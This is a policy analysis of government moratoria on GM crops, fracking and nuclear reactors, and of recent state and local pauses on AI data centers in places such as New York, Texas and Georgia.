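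In Maui County, the seed companies outspent their opponents by a much wider margin but lost the vote. Monsanto gave $5.1 million to the campaign against the 2014 moratorium on GM crops, Dow's seed business gave nearly $1.8 million and an industry council gave $1 million (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Biotech hui raises $8M to beat ballot initiative*). The campaign spent more than $7.2 million in total, the most of any campaign in Hawaii's history (Hofschneider, 2014, *Biotech Group Spent Historic $7M Against Maui GMO Farming Moratorium*). *Maui vs. Monsanto*, in the student magazine The Politic, says the moratorium's supporters spent about $60,000, though the 87-to-1 ratio in Civil Beat's *1000 Votes Maui GMO Farming Ban Squeaks By* (2014) implies a little more.

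| | California, 1976 (in 1986 dollars) | Maui County, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for the measure | $2.5 million | $60,000 to $90,000 |
| Spending against it | $8.1 million | $7.2 million |
| Spending against it per "no" vote | $2 | $328 |
| Vote in favor | 32.5% | 51.2% |

Thomas's California formula would have predicted a "yes" vote of about 35 percent in Maui, 16 points below the actual result. Only about 45,000 people voted on the question, and many of them lived near the fields or knew someone who worked in them. Advertising may matter less there than in a statewide campaign about an unfamiliar subject. The last few million dollars also probably paid for advertisements that people had already seen many times.

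California's milder moratorium took effect despite the vote there, and a federal judge soon blocked Maui's, so neither vote settled what the companies could do.

### Studies the industries paid for

South Australia's farmers and seed companies challenged the state's GM moratorium by testing the claim that it raised prices. Grain Producers South Australia and the Agricultural Biotechnology Council of Australia commissioned a price study from Mecardo, which Kym Anderson's independent review later used. The study found no premium, according to Lab Online's *Report questions SA's GM crop ban* (2018).

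The grain producers used the study to demand a full review within a year of the March 2018 election. They also pointed out that South Australia had sold no canola to France or Germany for three years, while Western Australia, which grew the most GM canola, had sold the two countries 1.16 million tonnes (Farm Tender, *Report finds no premiums for SA's GM Free status*). France and Germany prohibit commercial GM cultivation, so they were the kind of customers the moratorium was supposed to attract.

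The review went ahead, and its findings pleased the industry. CropLife Australia, which represents seed and pesticide companies, said in *Independent GM report confirms SA moratorium has cost farmers* (2019) that the findings mirrored Mecardo's. The price findings were almost certain to match, because Anderson had relied on Mecardo's data. His separate work on exports to the European Union supports the industry's case better, since it also found no clear advantage for South Australia.

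The industry overstated what Mecardo had shown. CropLife Australia's chief executive said in *New report confirms South Australian Government state ban on genetically modified crops* that the moratorium served "no purpose to anyone". The chairman of the grain producers was more careful, saying there was no premium "for the majority". The state government later accepted, as PIRSA reports, that farmers on Kangaroo Island did earn a premium, and it kept the ban there.

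Gas companies mostly pointed to the money drilling had brought to Pennsylvania. When New York announced its ban, the industry's state lobby told Bloomberg that shale energy had generated $2.1 billion in state and local taxes in Pennsylvania, and that communities there had received more than $630 million since 2012. Pennsylvania has thicker shale than New York, and these totals leave out the costs of drilling. Independent economists agreed with the industry that New York landowners had missed out on income, but disagreed about jobs. One industry-style projection of jobs in Pennsylvania was more than three times the later estimate.

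### Fracking without water

New York's ban covers wells that use at least 300,000 gallons of water for fracturing. Less than a month after officials completed the ban in 2015, Tioga Energy Partners applied to fracture a well with propane gel instead of water. Five landowners near the Pennsylvania border had agreed to let the company drill on their 53 acres, according to JD Supra's *New Battleground Emerges in New York Fracing Debate*.

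The company argued that propane would need less trucking and less fresh water, and would avoid much of the flaring, or burning off of gas, that follows ordinary fracking. But its plan included 15 days of flaring, as DeSmog's *How an Application for Propane Fracking Attempts to Circumvent New York's Fracking* (2019), an article critical of the project, points out. Propane can also explode, and a 2011 accident in Alberta burned about a dozen workers.

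The ban did not cover propane, but the company still needed a permit, and the state could require a separate environmental review. In April 2019 the environmental department wrote that the project could seriously affect the health and safety of workers and the public. In 2020, while the review was still at an early stage, the legislature halted propane fracking until the department had studied it.

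The technique was also losing its commercial appeal. GasFrac, the company that owned it, had drilled a test well in Ohio. The well was very expensive and produced half as much as neighboring wells fractured with water. GasFrac went bankrupt, and the buyer of its assets shelved the technology. Tioga Energy Partners might therefore have struggled to make money even with a permit.

A second company, Southern Tier CO2 to Clean Energy Solutions, proposed using liquid carbon dioxide. It said this would release natural gas and store the carbon dioxide underground, which could earn federal tax credits. In January 2024, lawmakers introduced a bill to ban the method. The bill passed the Assembly 98 to 50 and the Senate 46 to 16 that March, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Legislature Votes to Ban CO2 Fracking*. Governor Hochul signed it on December 21, as WAMC's *Hochul signs bill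 expanding New York's fracking ban* (2024) reports. Opponents of fracking had urged her to act sooner because they feared companies would apply for permits before she signed.

Both companies could make these proposals because New York had defined the banned activity by the main ingredient of the fracking fluid. Dryden's zoning law prohibited all oil and gas extraction, so using propane or carbon dioxide would not have been a way around it. But a statewide law like Dryden's would also have stopped the conventional vertical wells that New York had regulated for decades. With a narrow definition, lawmakers avoid banning activities they don't mind, but they have to amend the law when someone finds a substitute. New York had time to do this because drillers needed permits whatever they put down the well. Without that requirement, companies could have drilled before the legislature met.

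Companies also try to influence a law's definitions before it passes. In 2001 a North Dakota House committee considered restricting GM wheat, and an early draft covered plants made by fusing cells in a laboratory. A Monsanto manager objected that this went beyond the definition federal regulators used. The committee's next version left out cell fusion (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, *2001 House Standing Committee Minutes*, 2001).

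### Why Monsanto gave up on GM wheat

The North Dakota bill targeted Roundup Ready wheat, which Monsanto was developing to survive its weedkiller. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1338* began as a single sentence banning the sale of GM wheat seed until August 2003. Its sponsor, Representative Phillip Mueller, a wheat grower, said that eight of the state's top eleven export customers had shown resistance to GM wheat, and that Japan and the European Union bought over half of its exports.

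The House committee voted 14 to 0 for a version that allowed research to continue and would have lifted the restriction early if Canada, a major competitor, approved the crop. The full House passed a two-year moratorium, according to April Fairfield, then a member, in an account published by CropChoice.

At the Senate hearing in March, Monsanto's Michael Diamond said the company expected to launch the wheat between 2003 and 2005. Senator Kroeplin asked what was wrong with a restriction that would expire in July 2003. Diamond, who had already said that such a law would discourage research investment in the state, asked in return what purpose it would serve. The committee voted four to two to replace the moratorium with a study.

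Supporters of a moratorium did no better after that. In October 2002, the legislature's study committee blocked an attempt to add one to a bill (Schubert 2002, *ND lawmakers endorse study of GM wheat impacts*). Four months later, a Senate committee gutted Fairfield's bill, which would have required state approval for GM wheat (Pates 2003).

North Dakota therefore still had no law restricting GM wheat when Monsanto announced in May 2004 that it was deferring the crop (Monsanto, 2004). The company said that spring wheat planting had fallen by nearly 25 percent since 1997, and that the wheat industry was not united behind the crop because it would help only some growers. The project was also small, receiving less than $5 million of Monsanto's $500 million research budget that year. Monsanto did not mention state legislation.

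Export buyers probably mattered much more than state politics. About half of American wheat went abroad, and farmers had seen corn growers lose sales to the European Union after they began planting GM varieties. Those losses came to $300 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Firm Scraps Research on Designer Wheat*. Monsanto's spokesman denied that consumer acceptance had anything to do with the decision. But the lack of unity Monsanto complained about came largely from farmers' fear of losing customers. Even the National Association of Wheat Growers, which supported the company's work, told CBS News that Monsanto had decided the market wasn't ready.

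Not all farmers believed the buyers would leave. Greg Daws, president of the North Dakota Grain Growers Association, thought they were bluffing. The threat was never tested because Monsanto withdrew.

State politics may still have had some effect. According to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly, a lawyer for Monsanto told the study committee in March 2002 that threats of moratoria were affecting the company's ability to conduct research at North Dakota State University. The hearings also gave worried farmers a public platform. But if Monsanto had expected strong sales, it would have had little reason to drop the wheat just after legislators rejected the restrictions it opposed.

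### Did voluntary promises change any decisions?

In 2001, Monsanto promised North Dakota that it would work with the wheat industry on a grain-handling system with agreed limits on mixing. It said it would seek approval in the United States, Canada and Japan at the same time, and would not sell a crop that had "no place to go". To show that farmers could keep its wheat separate from other wheat, it cited research in which pollen had fertilized only 0.29 percent of plants three feet away.

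These promises do not seem to have been decisive. The House committee heard most of them a week before it voted unanimously for the restriction, and the Senate committee heard similar promises before it voted for a study. A representative of the state's grain dealers, whose members would have had to keep the two kinds of wheat apart, testified for the bill.

Australia's separation rules were more developed and may have helped to end some state moratoria. Victoria, New South Wales and Western Australia allowed GM canola after ministers agreed in 2005 how much GM material a non-GM load could contain. The rules gave those governments a practical answer to the main objection. South Australia had the same limit and grain handlers with similar experience, yet it kept its mainland ban until 2020. Workable separation made it easier for governments already inclined to lift a moratorium to do so.

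Voluntary drilling standards would have been less convincing in New York, where health officials doubted that even other states' binding rules were working. In Maryland, state agencies proposed some of the strictest rules in the country, but the legislature still chose a ban. Longmont, Colorado, got more from the industry by writing its own regulations, which the companies eventually agreed not to challenge. Unlike a voluntary standard, those regulations remained enforceable if a company changed its mind.

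## Why did some pauses lapse while others became permanent?

Company lobbying does not explain why some governments let a moratorium end while others turned it into a ban. The table compares 15 moratoria on fracking, nuclear power, GM crops and, in one case, uranium mining. The last column gives the year the pause ended or became a ban.

| Place and activity | Began | End condition | What happened | Ended |
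|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, fracking | 2008 | An environmental review | Became a ban | 2015 |
| Nova Scotia, fracking | 2011 | An expert review | Became a ban, which a later government lifted in 2025 | 2014 |
| Victoria, fracking | 2012 | Water studies and a parliamentary inquiry | Became a ban, later part of the constitution | 2017 |
| Fort Collins, fracking | 2013 | Five years | A court struck it down, and the state's highest court agreed in 2016 | 2014 |
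| Maryland, fracking | 2015 | October 2017 | Became a ban | 2017 |
| Northern Territory, fracking | 2016 | A public inquiry | The government lifted it | 2018 |
| Oregon, fracking | 2019 | January 2, 2025 | Reached its end date | 2025 |
| New Jersey, reactors | 1973 | Waste disposal that met federal standards | The legislature repealed it | 2026 |
| California, reactors | 1976 | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Still in force | |
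| Virginia, uranium mining | Early 1980s | A state permitting program | Still in force | |
| Illinois, reactors | Late 1980s | A federally approved means of waste disposal | The legislature lifted it in two steps | 2026 |
| Victoria, GM canola | About 2004 | A market review | The government lifted it | 2008 |
| South Australia's mainland, GM crops | About 2004 | A date, most recently 2025 | Parliament lifted it | 2020 |
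| Tasmania, GM crops | Early 2000s | A date, now 2029 | Still in force | |
| Switzerland, GM crops | 2005 | A date, now the end of 2030 | Still in force | |

Four of the pauses became bans, governments or legislatures lifted five, a court struck down one, and four are still in force. Only Oregon's ended because it reached its expiration date.

### Two Australian inquiries

The Northern Territory, a large, thinly populated part of Australia, paused fracking in September 2016 and had a panel led by a judge, Rachel Pepper, study the practice. The panel worked for 15 months, held 151 public hearings and 52 community forums, and received 1,257 submissions, according to the Scientific Inquiry into Hydraulic Fracturing in the Northern Territory's *Community Update #31* (2018). Its final report made 135 recommendations, and the panel believed that carrying out all of them could reduce the risks to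 an acceptable level. One recommendation was that shale gas from the territory should cause no net increase in Australia's greenhouse gas emissions.

Pepper said that whether to lift the moratorium was "a political decision that rests with the Government alone". The government took three weeks to decide. On April 17, 2018, it accepted every recommendation and lifted the pause, according to the Northern Territory Government's *Government accepts all recommendations of the inquiry*. It also appointed David Ritchie, a member of the panel, to report independently on how well officials were carrying out the recommendations.

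The pause lasted 19 months, but the first gas deliveries came another eight years after it ended. Mining Weekly's *Australia's new shale basin Beetaloo sends first gas to market* (2026) reports that Tamboran Resources and a partner sent the first gas from the Beetaloo basin to the city of Darwin on September 1, 2026. The moratorium took up only about a sixth of the time between its start and those deliveries. Companies spent much of the rest exploring, drilling test wells and building a pipeline, for which the territory's government guaranteed a loan. They still need billions of dollars' worth of pipelines to produce gas on a large scale.

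A Liberal-led government in Victoria, Australia, paused fracking in 2012. In May 2015 a new Labor government gave a committee of the state's upper house six months to investigate onshore unconventional gas, which companies extract from shale, coal seams or other dense rock. The committee considered a permanent ban and a five-year extension of the moratorium, but neither won a majority, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into onshore unconventional gas in Victoria* (2015). Its members did agree on 15 recommendations in case an industry went ahead, including a health review and groundwater tests before any drilling.

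The committee split partly along party lines. Dunn (2015), a Greens member who supported a ban, told parliament in *Final Report speech* that four Liberal–National Coalition members wanted to extend the pause, two Labor members wanted a permanent ban, and another Labor member wanted a three-year pause.

David Davis, the committee's Liberal chair, blamed the government for the weak result, because it had offered scientific help too late and had not paid for members to visit places in Queensland, New South Wales or overseas where companies were already producing this kind of gas. Davis wrote that the committee therefore could not recommend even a cautious start to drilling. The committee thought Victoria probably had shale gas but could not confirm it, because the moratorium had limited exploration.

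The committee that ran Victoria's unconventional gas inquiry said it could not reach a definite conclusion for or against keeping the pause. The gas industry's lobby, APPEA, argued in *Time to lift natural gas exploration bans* (2015) that the inquiry had presented no scientific evidence for keeping it. The government left the pause in place while it considered what to do, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Unconventional Gas Inquiry Reports Delivered To Government* (2015). In March 2017 parliament replaced the pause with a permanent ban. The government said the ban would protect the "clean, green" reputation of the state's farms, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Fracking Banned In Victoria, Giving Certainty To Farmers* (2017).

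The same law extended a pause on onshore drilling for conventional gas, which flows without fracking, until June 2020 so that researchers could study the risks. After three years of research, they concluded that this drilling would not compromise the state's environment, and the government decided to allow it again from July 2021, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Backing The Science, Protecting Farmers And Boosting Jobs* (2020). By contrast, the government had banned fracking after an inquiry that reached no conclusion.

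Allowing conventional drilling again has made little difference so far. The Labor government later invited companies to explore two areas near the coast, but no company met the basic criteria for applying, according to *Higher prices and more pollution* (2026), an article against new drilling by the campaign group Environment Victoria.

Labor also put the fracking ban in the state constitution in 2021. Parliament can now repeal or weaken it only with the votes of three fifths of all members in each house. The treasurer, Tim Pallas, told members that the bill would make it harder for a future parliament to change the ban, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Constitution Amendment (Fracking Ban) Bill 2020* (2020).

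The Coalition returned to power in the November 28, 2026 election. With votes still to count, it had won 48 of the 88 lower-house seats, according to Xinhua's *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria* (2026). It would need 53 votes there to lift the ban. Three minor parties will also be able to block the new government's plans, according to The Fifth Estate's *On hopes for the Greens in Victoria* (2026).

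The Coalition may not want to lift the ban. The Nationals' *More gas, fewer poles and wires* sets out its energy plan, which promises new conventional gas projects and does not mention fracking. Environment Victoria has urged the new premier, Jess Wilson, to rule out fracking, because companies could use conventional exploration to look for gas that they would need fracking to extract. Nobody has yet tested whether the three-fifths rule can stop a government that wants to allow fracking.

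### How fracking became legal again in Nova Scotia and Oregon

Nova Scotia's ban had no special protection. The Canadian province paused fracking in 2011, and in 2014 an expert panel advised it to wait. A Liberal government then passed a law against high-volume fracking in shale. According to the Nova Scotia Legislature's *Petroleum Resources Act (amended)* (2014), the bill let officials make exceptions for testing and research. It also allowed the energy minister to review fracking, but it did not require a review or set a date for reconsidering the ban.

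In February 2025 Nova Scotia Premier Tim Houston's government introduced a bill covering five laws on farming, energy and natural resources. The government said one of the changes would "create the potential" for fracking (Government of Nova Scotia, 2025). Houston argued that the province had to become more self-reliant to withstand American tariffs, according to Castanet's *Nova Scotia government bill would lift ban on fracking, uranium exploration*.

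Claudia Chender, leader of Nova Scotia's New Democratic Party, said the plan had come "out of nowhere" and called for it to be halted until the government had consulted people properly (CTV News, *N.S. NDP calls for immediate pause on plans*). The legislature passed the bill anyway, ending a ban that had lasted about ten years. Days later, the province's 13 Mi'kmaw chiefs wrote to Houston that they still opposed onshore drilling (CTV News, *Mi’kmaw chiefs oppose lifting of fracking ban in Nova Scotia*).

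Oregon's fracking moratorium ended without a vote because the law that created it, the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2623* (2019), set its repeal for January 2, 2025. The first version of the bill would have stopped fracking until January 2030, but an amendment moved the end date to January 2025, according to a staff summary from the Oregon Legislature. The Senate passed the shorter pause 17 to 11.

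Little business in Oregon depended on fracking. No company was fracking there when the moratorium bill passed, and only a few were exploring, according to The Washington Times (2019). Some companies might have wanted to frack later. Alta Mesa Holdings had leased about 200,000 acres in eastern Oregon, and Representative Cliff Bentz had objected to an earlier moratorium bill because it would take away that opportunity.

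Cost had influenced the earlier bills. Oil & Gas 360 reports that a 2015 proposal died in committee because lawmakers did not want to spend $750,000 on writing rules. The next version did not require agencies to write any. A pause without a study or new rules costs the state little, but lawmakers are no better informed when it expires.

### Switzerland's repeated extensions

In Oregon, lawmakers could let the pause lapse by doing nothing. Swiss lawmakers have had the same choice since 2005, when voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially. Researchers may still run field trials, and companies may sell GM food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

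Before Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops expired in 2010, the Federal Council asked parliament to extend it by three years to allow time to develop the scientific basis for a decision (*GMO-free agriculture*, 2009). A publicly funded research program then found no specific harm from GM crops, but parliament kept extending the moratorium.

Switzerland's reasons for pausing GM crops changed over time. By the end of 2015, the government wanted time to work out how to protect farmers and consumers who did not want GM crops, and how to define regions where other farmers could grow them, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. Research on whether the crops are harmful could not settle these coexistence problems. When the lower house voted in 2021 to continue the pause until 2025, it also refused to exempt gene-edited plants, according to AgbioInvestor's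 *Switzerland Extends Genetic Engineering Moratorium* (2021).

In June 2025 the Swiss parliament extended the moratorium for the fifth time, to the end of 2030, by which point a pause originally set for five years will have lasted 25. A parliamentary committee had proposed only two more years, but the government argued for five. Swissinfo reports that no senator voted against the extension and two abstained.

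Opposition may be weak partly because the Swiss moratorium doesn't restrict research or imports. The association scienceindustries, which represents chemical, drug and life sciences companies, has also been fighting over a separate law, because it wants Switzerland's rules on new breeding methods, such as gene editing, to be closer to the European Union's.

### Testing four explanations

Whether a moratorium lapsed or became permanent might depend on what the studies found, on a change of government, on how much the local industry had to gain, or on the default rule, meaning whether the pause ends or continues if nobody acts. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these explanations. The table also probably includes too many bans and too few pauses that lapsed, because long disputes produce reports, lawsuits and news coverage, while a town's six-month pause may expire almost unnoticed. Nor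 are the cases independent, since New York's health officials had read Maryland's health study. Even so, each explanation fails to account for some of the cases.

Governments that received similar advice made different decisions, which suggests that findings did not decide the outcome. Maryland's agencies and the Northern Territory's panel both concluded that strict rules could make the risks of fracking acceptable, but Maryland banned it and the territory allowed it. Switzerland kept its moratorium on GM crops after reassuring research. South Australia kept GM crops off its mainland for 13 years after its advisory committee recommended allowing them there.

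Review findings are a better explanation for the outcomes in New York, where health officials advised against fracking, and in Victoria, which lifted its pauses on GM canola and conventional gas after reviews. But those governments may have received the advice they already wanted. In the Northern Territory, the inquiry probably influenced the conditions for drilling more than whether it was allowed.

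A change of government helps explain why Nova Scotia and South Australia lifted their prohibitions, and why Victoria's pause on fracking became a ban. It cannot explain the Northern Territory, where the same government imposed and lifted the pause, or Illinois, where the same governor vetoed one repeal and later signed two others. In Maryland, a Democratic governor's agencies recommended drilling, but his Republican successor signed the ban. California has kept its nuclear moratorium for 50 years under governors of both parties. The explanation can also seem stronger than it is, because most places change government at some point during a ten-year moratorium.

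The size of the local industry seems to explain the Northern Territory's decision. The Beetaloo Basin holds an estimated 430 trillion cubic feet of gas, although companies will be able to extract only part of it, according to the Territory Coordinator's *First gas flows from the Beetaloo*. Maryland had little shale, so it could ban fracking at little economic cost. But Oregon let its moratorium lapse even though it had no fracking industry, and Nova Scotia lifted its ban after 14 years without one. Illinois had more reactors than any other state and still restricted new ones for over three decades.

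A moratorium also affects how large an industry becomes. Companies that cannot explore for gas do not know how much they are missing, and they employ few people who might campaign for them. Whether a pause lasts may therefore depend more on what companies expect to earn than on their current size. Illinois and New Jersey lifted their nuclear restrictions when rising demand for electricity made new reactors more attractive.

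The default, or what happens if lawmakers do not act, explains why California's and Virginia's moratoria have lasted so long and why Oregon's lapsed. California's legislature must act to end its moratorium before the waste condition is met, while Oregon's would have had to act to keep its own. Inaction would also have ended the pauses in Maryland and Switzerland, but lawmakers there voted to continue the halt. In the Northern Territory, Illinois and New Jersey, inaction would have kept the restrictions, but officials lifted them. Lawmakers also choose the default, so a pause may be brief because its supporters never felt strongly about it.

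The default therefore probably matters most when few people are pushing for change, which fits the decades when few utilities wanted to build reactors. When many people oppose a technology, an end date may only lead to another vote, but that vote gives lawmakers a regular chance to change their minds. Switzerland's parliament has had to reconsider its moratorium five times since 2005, whereas California's legislature can leave its moratorium in place indefinitely without voting. In Victoria, lawmakers will need more than an ordinary majority if they decide to lift the fracking ban.

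## What pauses have states and towns placed on AI data centers?

Pauses on AI data centers are much newer than most pauses on fracking, nuclear power and GM crops, and many have not yet reached their end dates. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor imposed a one-year pause, and Texas's governor imposed one that lasted about eight weeks. Hundreds of towns and counties have also acted on their own.

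People object to data centers for similar reasons in most places. A large campus may draw 100 to 300 megawatts of electricity and use 300,000 to 500,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, according to Bommarito. The cooling equipment makes constant noise, and a finished facility may employ only 50 to 150 people. Many towns also have zoning codes that don't mention data centers, so officials have no rules to apply when a developer proposes one.

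### Maine's veto

A Maine bill would have paused data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in Albany. It would have been the country's first statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in the town of Jay.

Bills elsewhere made less progress. As of early June, a Georgia bill to stop local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028 had not advanced past introduction, and neither had a Maryland bill to ban their construction. By late July, at least 15 states had considered a statewide moratorium, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center report cited by S&P Global.

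### New York's order and New York's bill

New York has two separate measures that each include a one-year pause. The legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which the law firm Linklaters (2026) describes as the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in the United States.

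| | Hochul's executive order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | 50 megawatts or more | More than 20 megawatts |
| What it pauses | State environmental permits | Certain new permits |
| Length of the pause | Up to one year | One year |
| Other provisions | A study of data centers' effects, and work on a possible grid fund paid for by developers | Permanent rules on environmental review, electricity and water rates, public hearings and labor |
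| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Unsigned |

The order does not cover permits from local governments, as the law firm Foley (2026) explains, so it is narrower than the phrase "statewide moratorium" suggests. A developer who needs only zoning approval and a building permit can go ahead, but one with an incomplete application at the state's environmental department has to wait. The difference between 20 and 50 megawatts matters mainly for medium-sized projects, because the largest campuses are well above both limits.

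Hochul's staff told Axios that she used an order because it was the quickest way to act, and that she would keep working with legislators on the bill (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). Utility Dive reports that the order also gave officials time to study the bill, which would impose requirements on existing data centers as well as new ones. The public broadcaster BTPM (2026) describes the order as more exploratory and calls the bill's permanent rules a likely reason for the governor's caution.

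Those permanent rules are the main difference between the two measures. The bill would create new electricity and water rates for large data centers and require environmental impact assessments and labor protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. If the order expires and nothing replaces it, New York will have a study but no new rules.

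It is not entirely clear what would happen to the pause if the state's environmental review ran late. State assemblymember Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, welcomes the order on the understanding that the pause will last until the review is complete. But the law firms and news reports describe a limit of one year. If the review takes longer, Hochul would presumably have to extend the pause or let it lapse.

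Hochul had not signed the bill by December 2, when its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that a New York governor's ten days to decide start only when the legislature delivers a bill, and that the two sides often agree on when to deliver it. The delay therefore does not necessarily mean Hochul will reject the bill. She could also sign it on the condition that legislators amend it afterward.

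The bill's one-year pause would start when the governor signed it. If she signed it in December 2026 without changing that provision, New York would have a pause on data centers above 20 megawatts until December 2027, five months after the executive order is due to end.

A lot of proposed construction depends on the outcome. As of May 2026, data centers had asked to draw nearly 12 gigawatts from New York's grid, according to Linklaters, with more than 8 gigawatts of that requested in 2025. A request does not commit a company to build, so the pause is probably holding up much less than 12 gigawatts.

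### Eight weeks in Texas

Texas had spent a decade attracting data centers. In 2015 Governor Greg Abbott signed a law exempting large ones from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026, rural communities were fighting new projects. At a stop in his reelection campaign that June, Abbott said the state should end the tax break and keep AI data centers out of rural neighborhoods, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

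Abbott paused data centers in two steps. In August he asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, and its electricity regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection, and he stopped them from approving new connections in the meantime. On September 21 he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues permits for air pollution and construction runoff, to withhold all permits from data centers until state agencies finished reviewing their effects on the grid and water supplies.

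After the second pause began, the commission's automated filing system kept approving some construction permits. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed this in October. The commission then suspended 17 approvals, shut down the system and required paper applications that its staff could check.

Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. Ten days later, his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information about data centers' effects on nearby communities, and by November 16 the commission was issuing permits again. One of the first was for a gas-fired power plant of about 750 megawatts for SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center in the Rio Grande Valley.

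ERCOT had gathered the information but not reported on it. In his September letter, Abbott told the commission to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article. ERCOT planned to deliver its findings on December 10 and discuss them with regulators a week later. The information also covered only one of several subjects Abbott had asked officials to examine.

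Hinojosa had called the pause a "scam" during the campaign and predicted that Abbott would lift it the day after the election. The timing supports her suspicion. Abbott had a reason to act in November, since ERCOT reported on November 5 that it had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects, enough for a meaningful analysis. But he could have waited four more weeks for that analysis.

Governor-elect Hinojosa wants a new pause that lasts until the legislature passes permanent protections. She told a television station that it would apply to "any new permits", so projects that get permits before she takes office may be exempt. She cannot impose the pause until she takes office on January 19, 2027, a week after the legislature convenes. She can then replace Abbott's directives and choose the chairs of the environmental commission and the utility regulator.

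Her pause could last much of the year, because bills that Texas passes in the spring generally take effect on September 1, more than seven months after she takes office. The laws she wants would require developers to show that households will not pay more for power or water, and would give communities a say in where data centers go. Repealing the tax exemption may be easier, since 23 state senators already support repeal, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee.

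Since winning, Hinojosa has tried to reassure business. She told CNN that she does not hate data centers but objects to how they are "taking advantage of Texas". Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's decision would make a compromise harder, because Democrats would press Hinojosa to be tougher on developers.

### How many local pauses are there?

As of April 2026, Bommarito had found 222 state and local moratoria on data centers, renewable energy and battery storage in 30 states. About 207 of them covered data centers. The inventory includes some moratoria that governments had only proposed, so the number in force was lower. Ohio had 35, Michigan 34 and Georgia 24, all of which covered data centers.

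Most of the pauses were very recent. Among those with a known date, governments adopted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Governments often followed their neighbors. A planning official in Northville, Michigan, said the city had seen what was happening in surrounding communities and wanted to be "proactive". A pause can also push developers into the next town, which may then adopt its own.

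Bommarito's figures on length and content come from samples that mix data centers with other projects, although 83 percent of the texts in the largest sample concern data centers. Among the 154 texts that gave a length, the median was 365 days, and half ran for between six months and a year. In a sample of 98 moratoria, Bommarito recorded 17 extensions, a rate of 17.3 percent. That rate will probably rise, because many of the pauses were too new in April to have needed an extension.

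Only 23.6 percent of the 348 texts contain detailed findings about why the pause is necessary. About half cite effects on energy or the grid, but only 9.2 percent provide for an assessment of those effects. Similarly, 42.5 percent cite effects on water, but 12.9 percent provide for an assessment of them. Nearly 59 percent do not define the kind of project they are pausing, so a developer could argue that a "server farm" is not a data center.

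The number of local pauses has grown quickly since April, but the newer counts vary widely:

- Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, put the total at over 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them from 2026.
- The Bipartisan Policy Center identified only 54 local moratoria in its report of July 29.
- The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).
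- By October 7, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had adopted a moratorium or ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

These numbers cannot show a trend, because 54 and "over 300" appeared within a month of each other. Some counts include permanent bans or failed attempts, and the smaller ones may omit many small towns. The higher figures are more plausible, because Bommarito had already found about 207 data center measures by April.

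Local pauses have also spread well beyond the Midwest and South, where most early ones were. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

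### How much construction have they delayed?

The pauses probably delay much less construction than their number suggests. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects in places with moratoria and found that the pauses were likely to delay only three. Those three accounted for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in those places, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts of data centers to open across the country in 2027.

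Most of the pauses would not delay the projects, because they did not cover the site, did not stop the permit that the developer still needed, or would end too soon to affect the schedule. SemiAnalysis's October estimate does not include Texas's permit pause, which was still in force when the estimate was published.

Many localities with moratoria also have no proposed projects to delay. Governments are increasingly acting before anyone proposes a project, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, a newsletter on the political risks to data centers. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium in November although it had no applications for the very large data centers the measure covers.

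An audit of planned projects can miss those that developers have abandoned or never proposed. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer wanted to build a $1 billion data center campus, backed by Meta, on more than 1,000 acres. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew its rezoning request. A much larger estimate, that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by early 2025, covers every kind of opposition, not only moratoria, most of which did not exist yet.

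### How have local pauses ended?

Georgia has some of the clearest examples, because its counties and cities started early and usually chose short pauses. The city of Social Circle adopted a 90-day moratorium in September 2025 and extended it once. In January 2026 it replaced the moratorium with a permanent rule requiring a special use permit for data centers. Coweta County, where a developer had proposed a campus costing about $17 billion, finished its permanent ordinance in December 2025, within the original 180 days of its moratorium.

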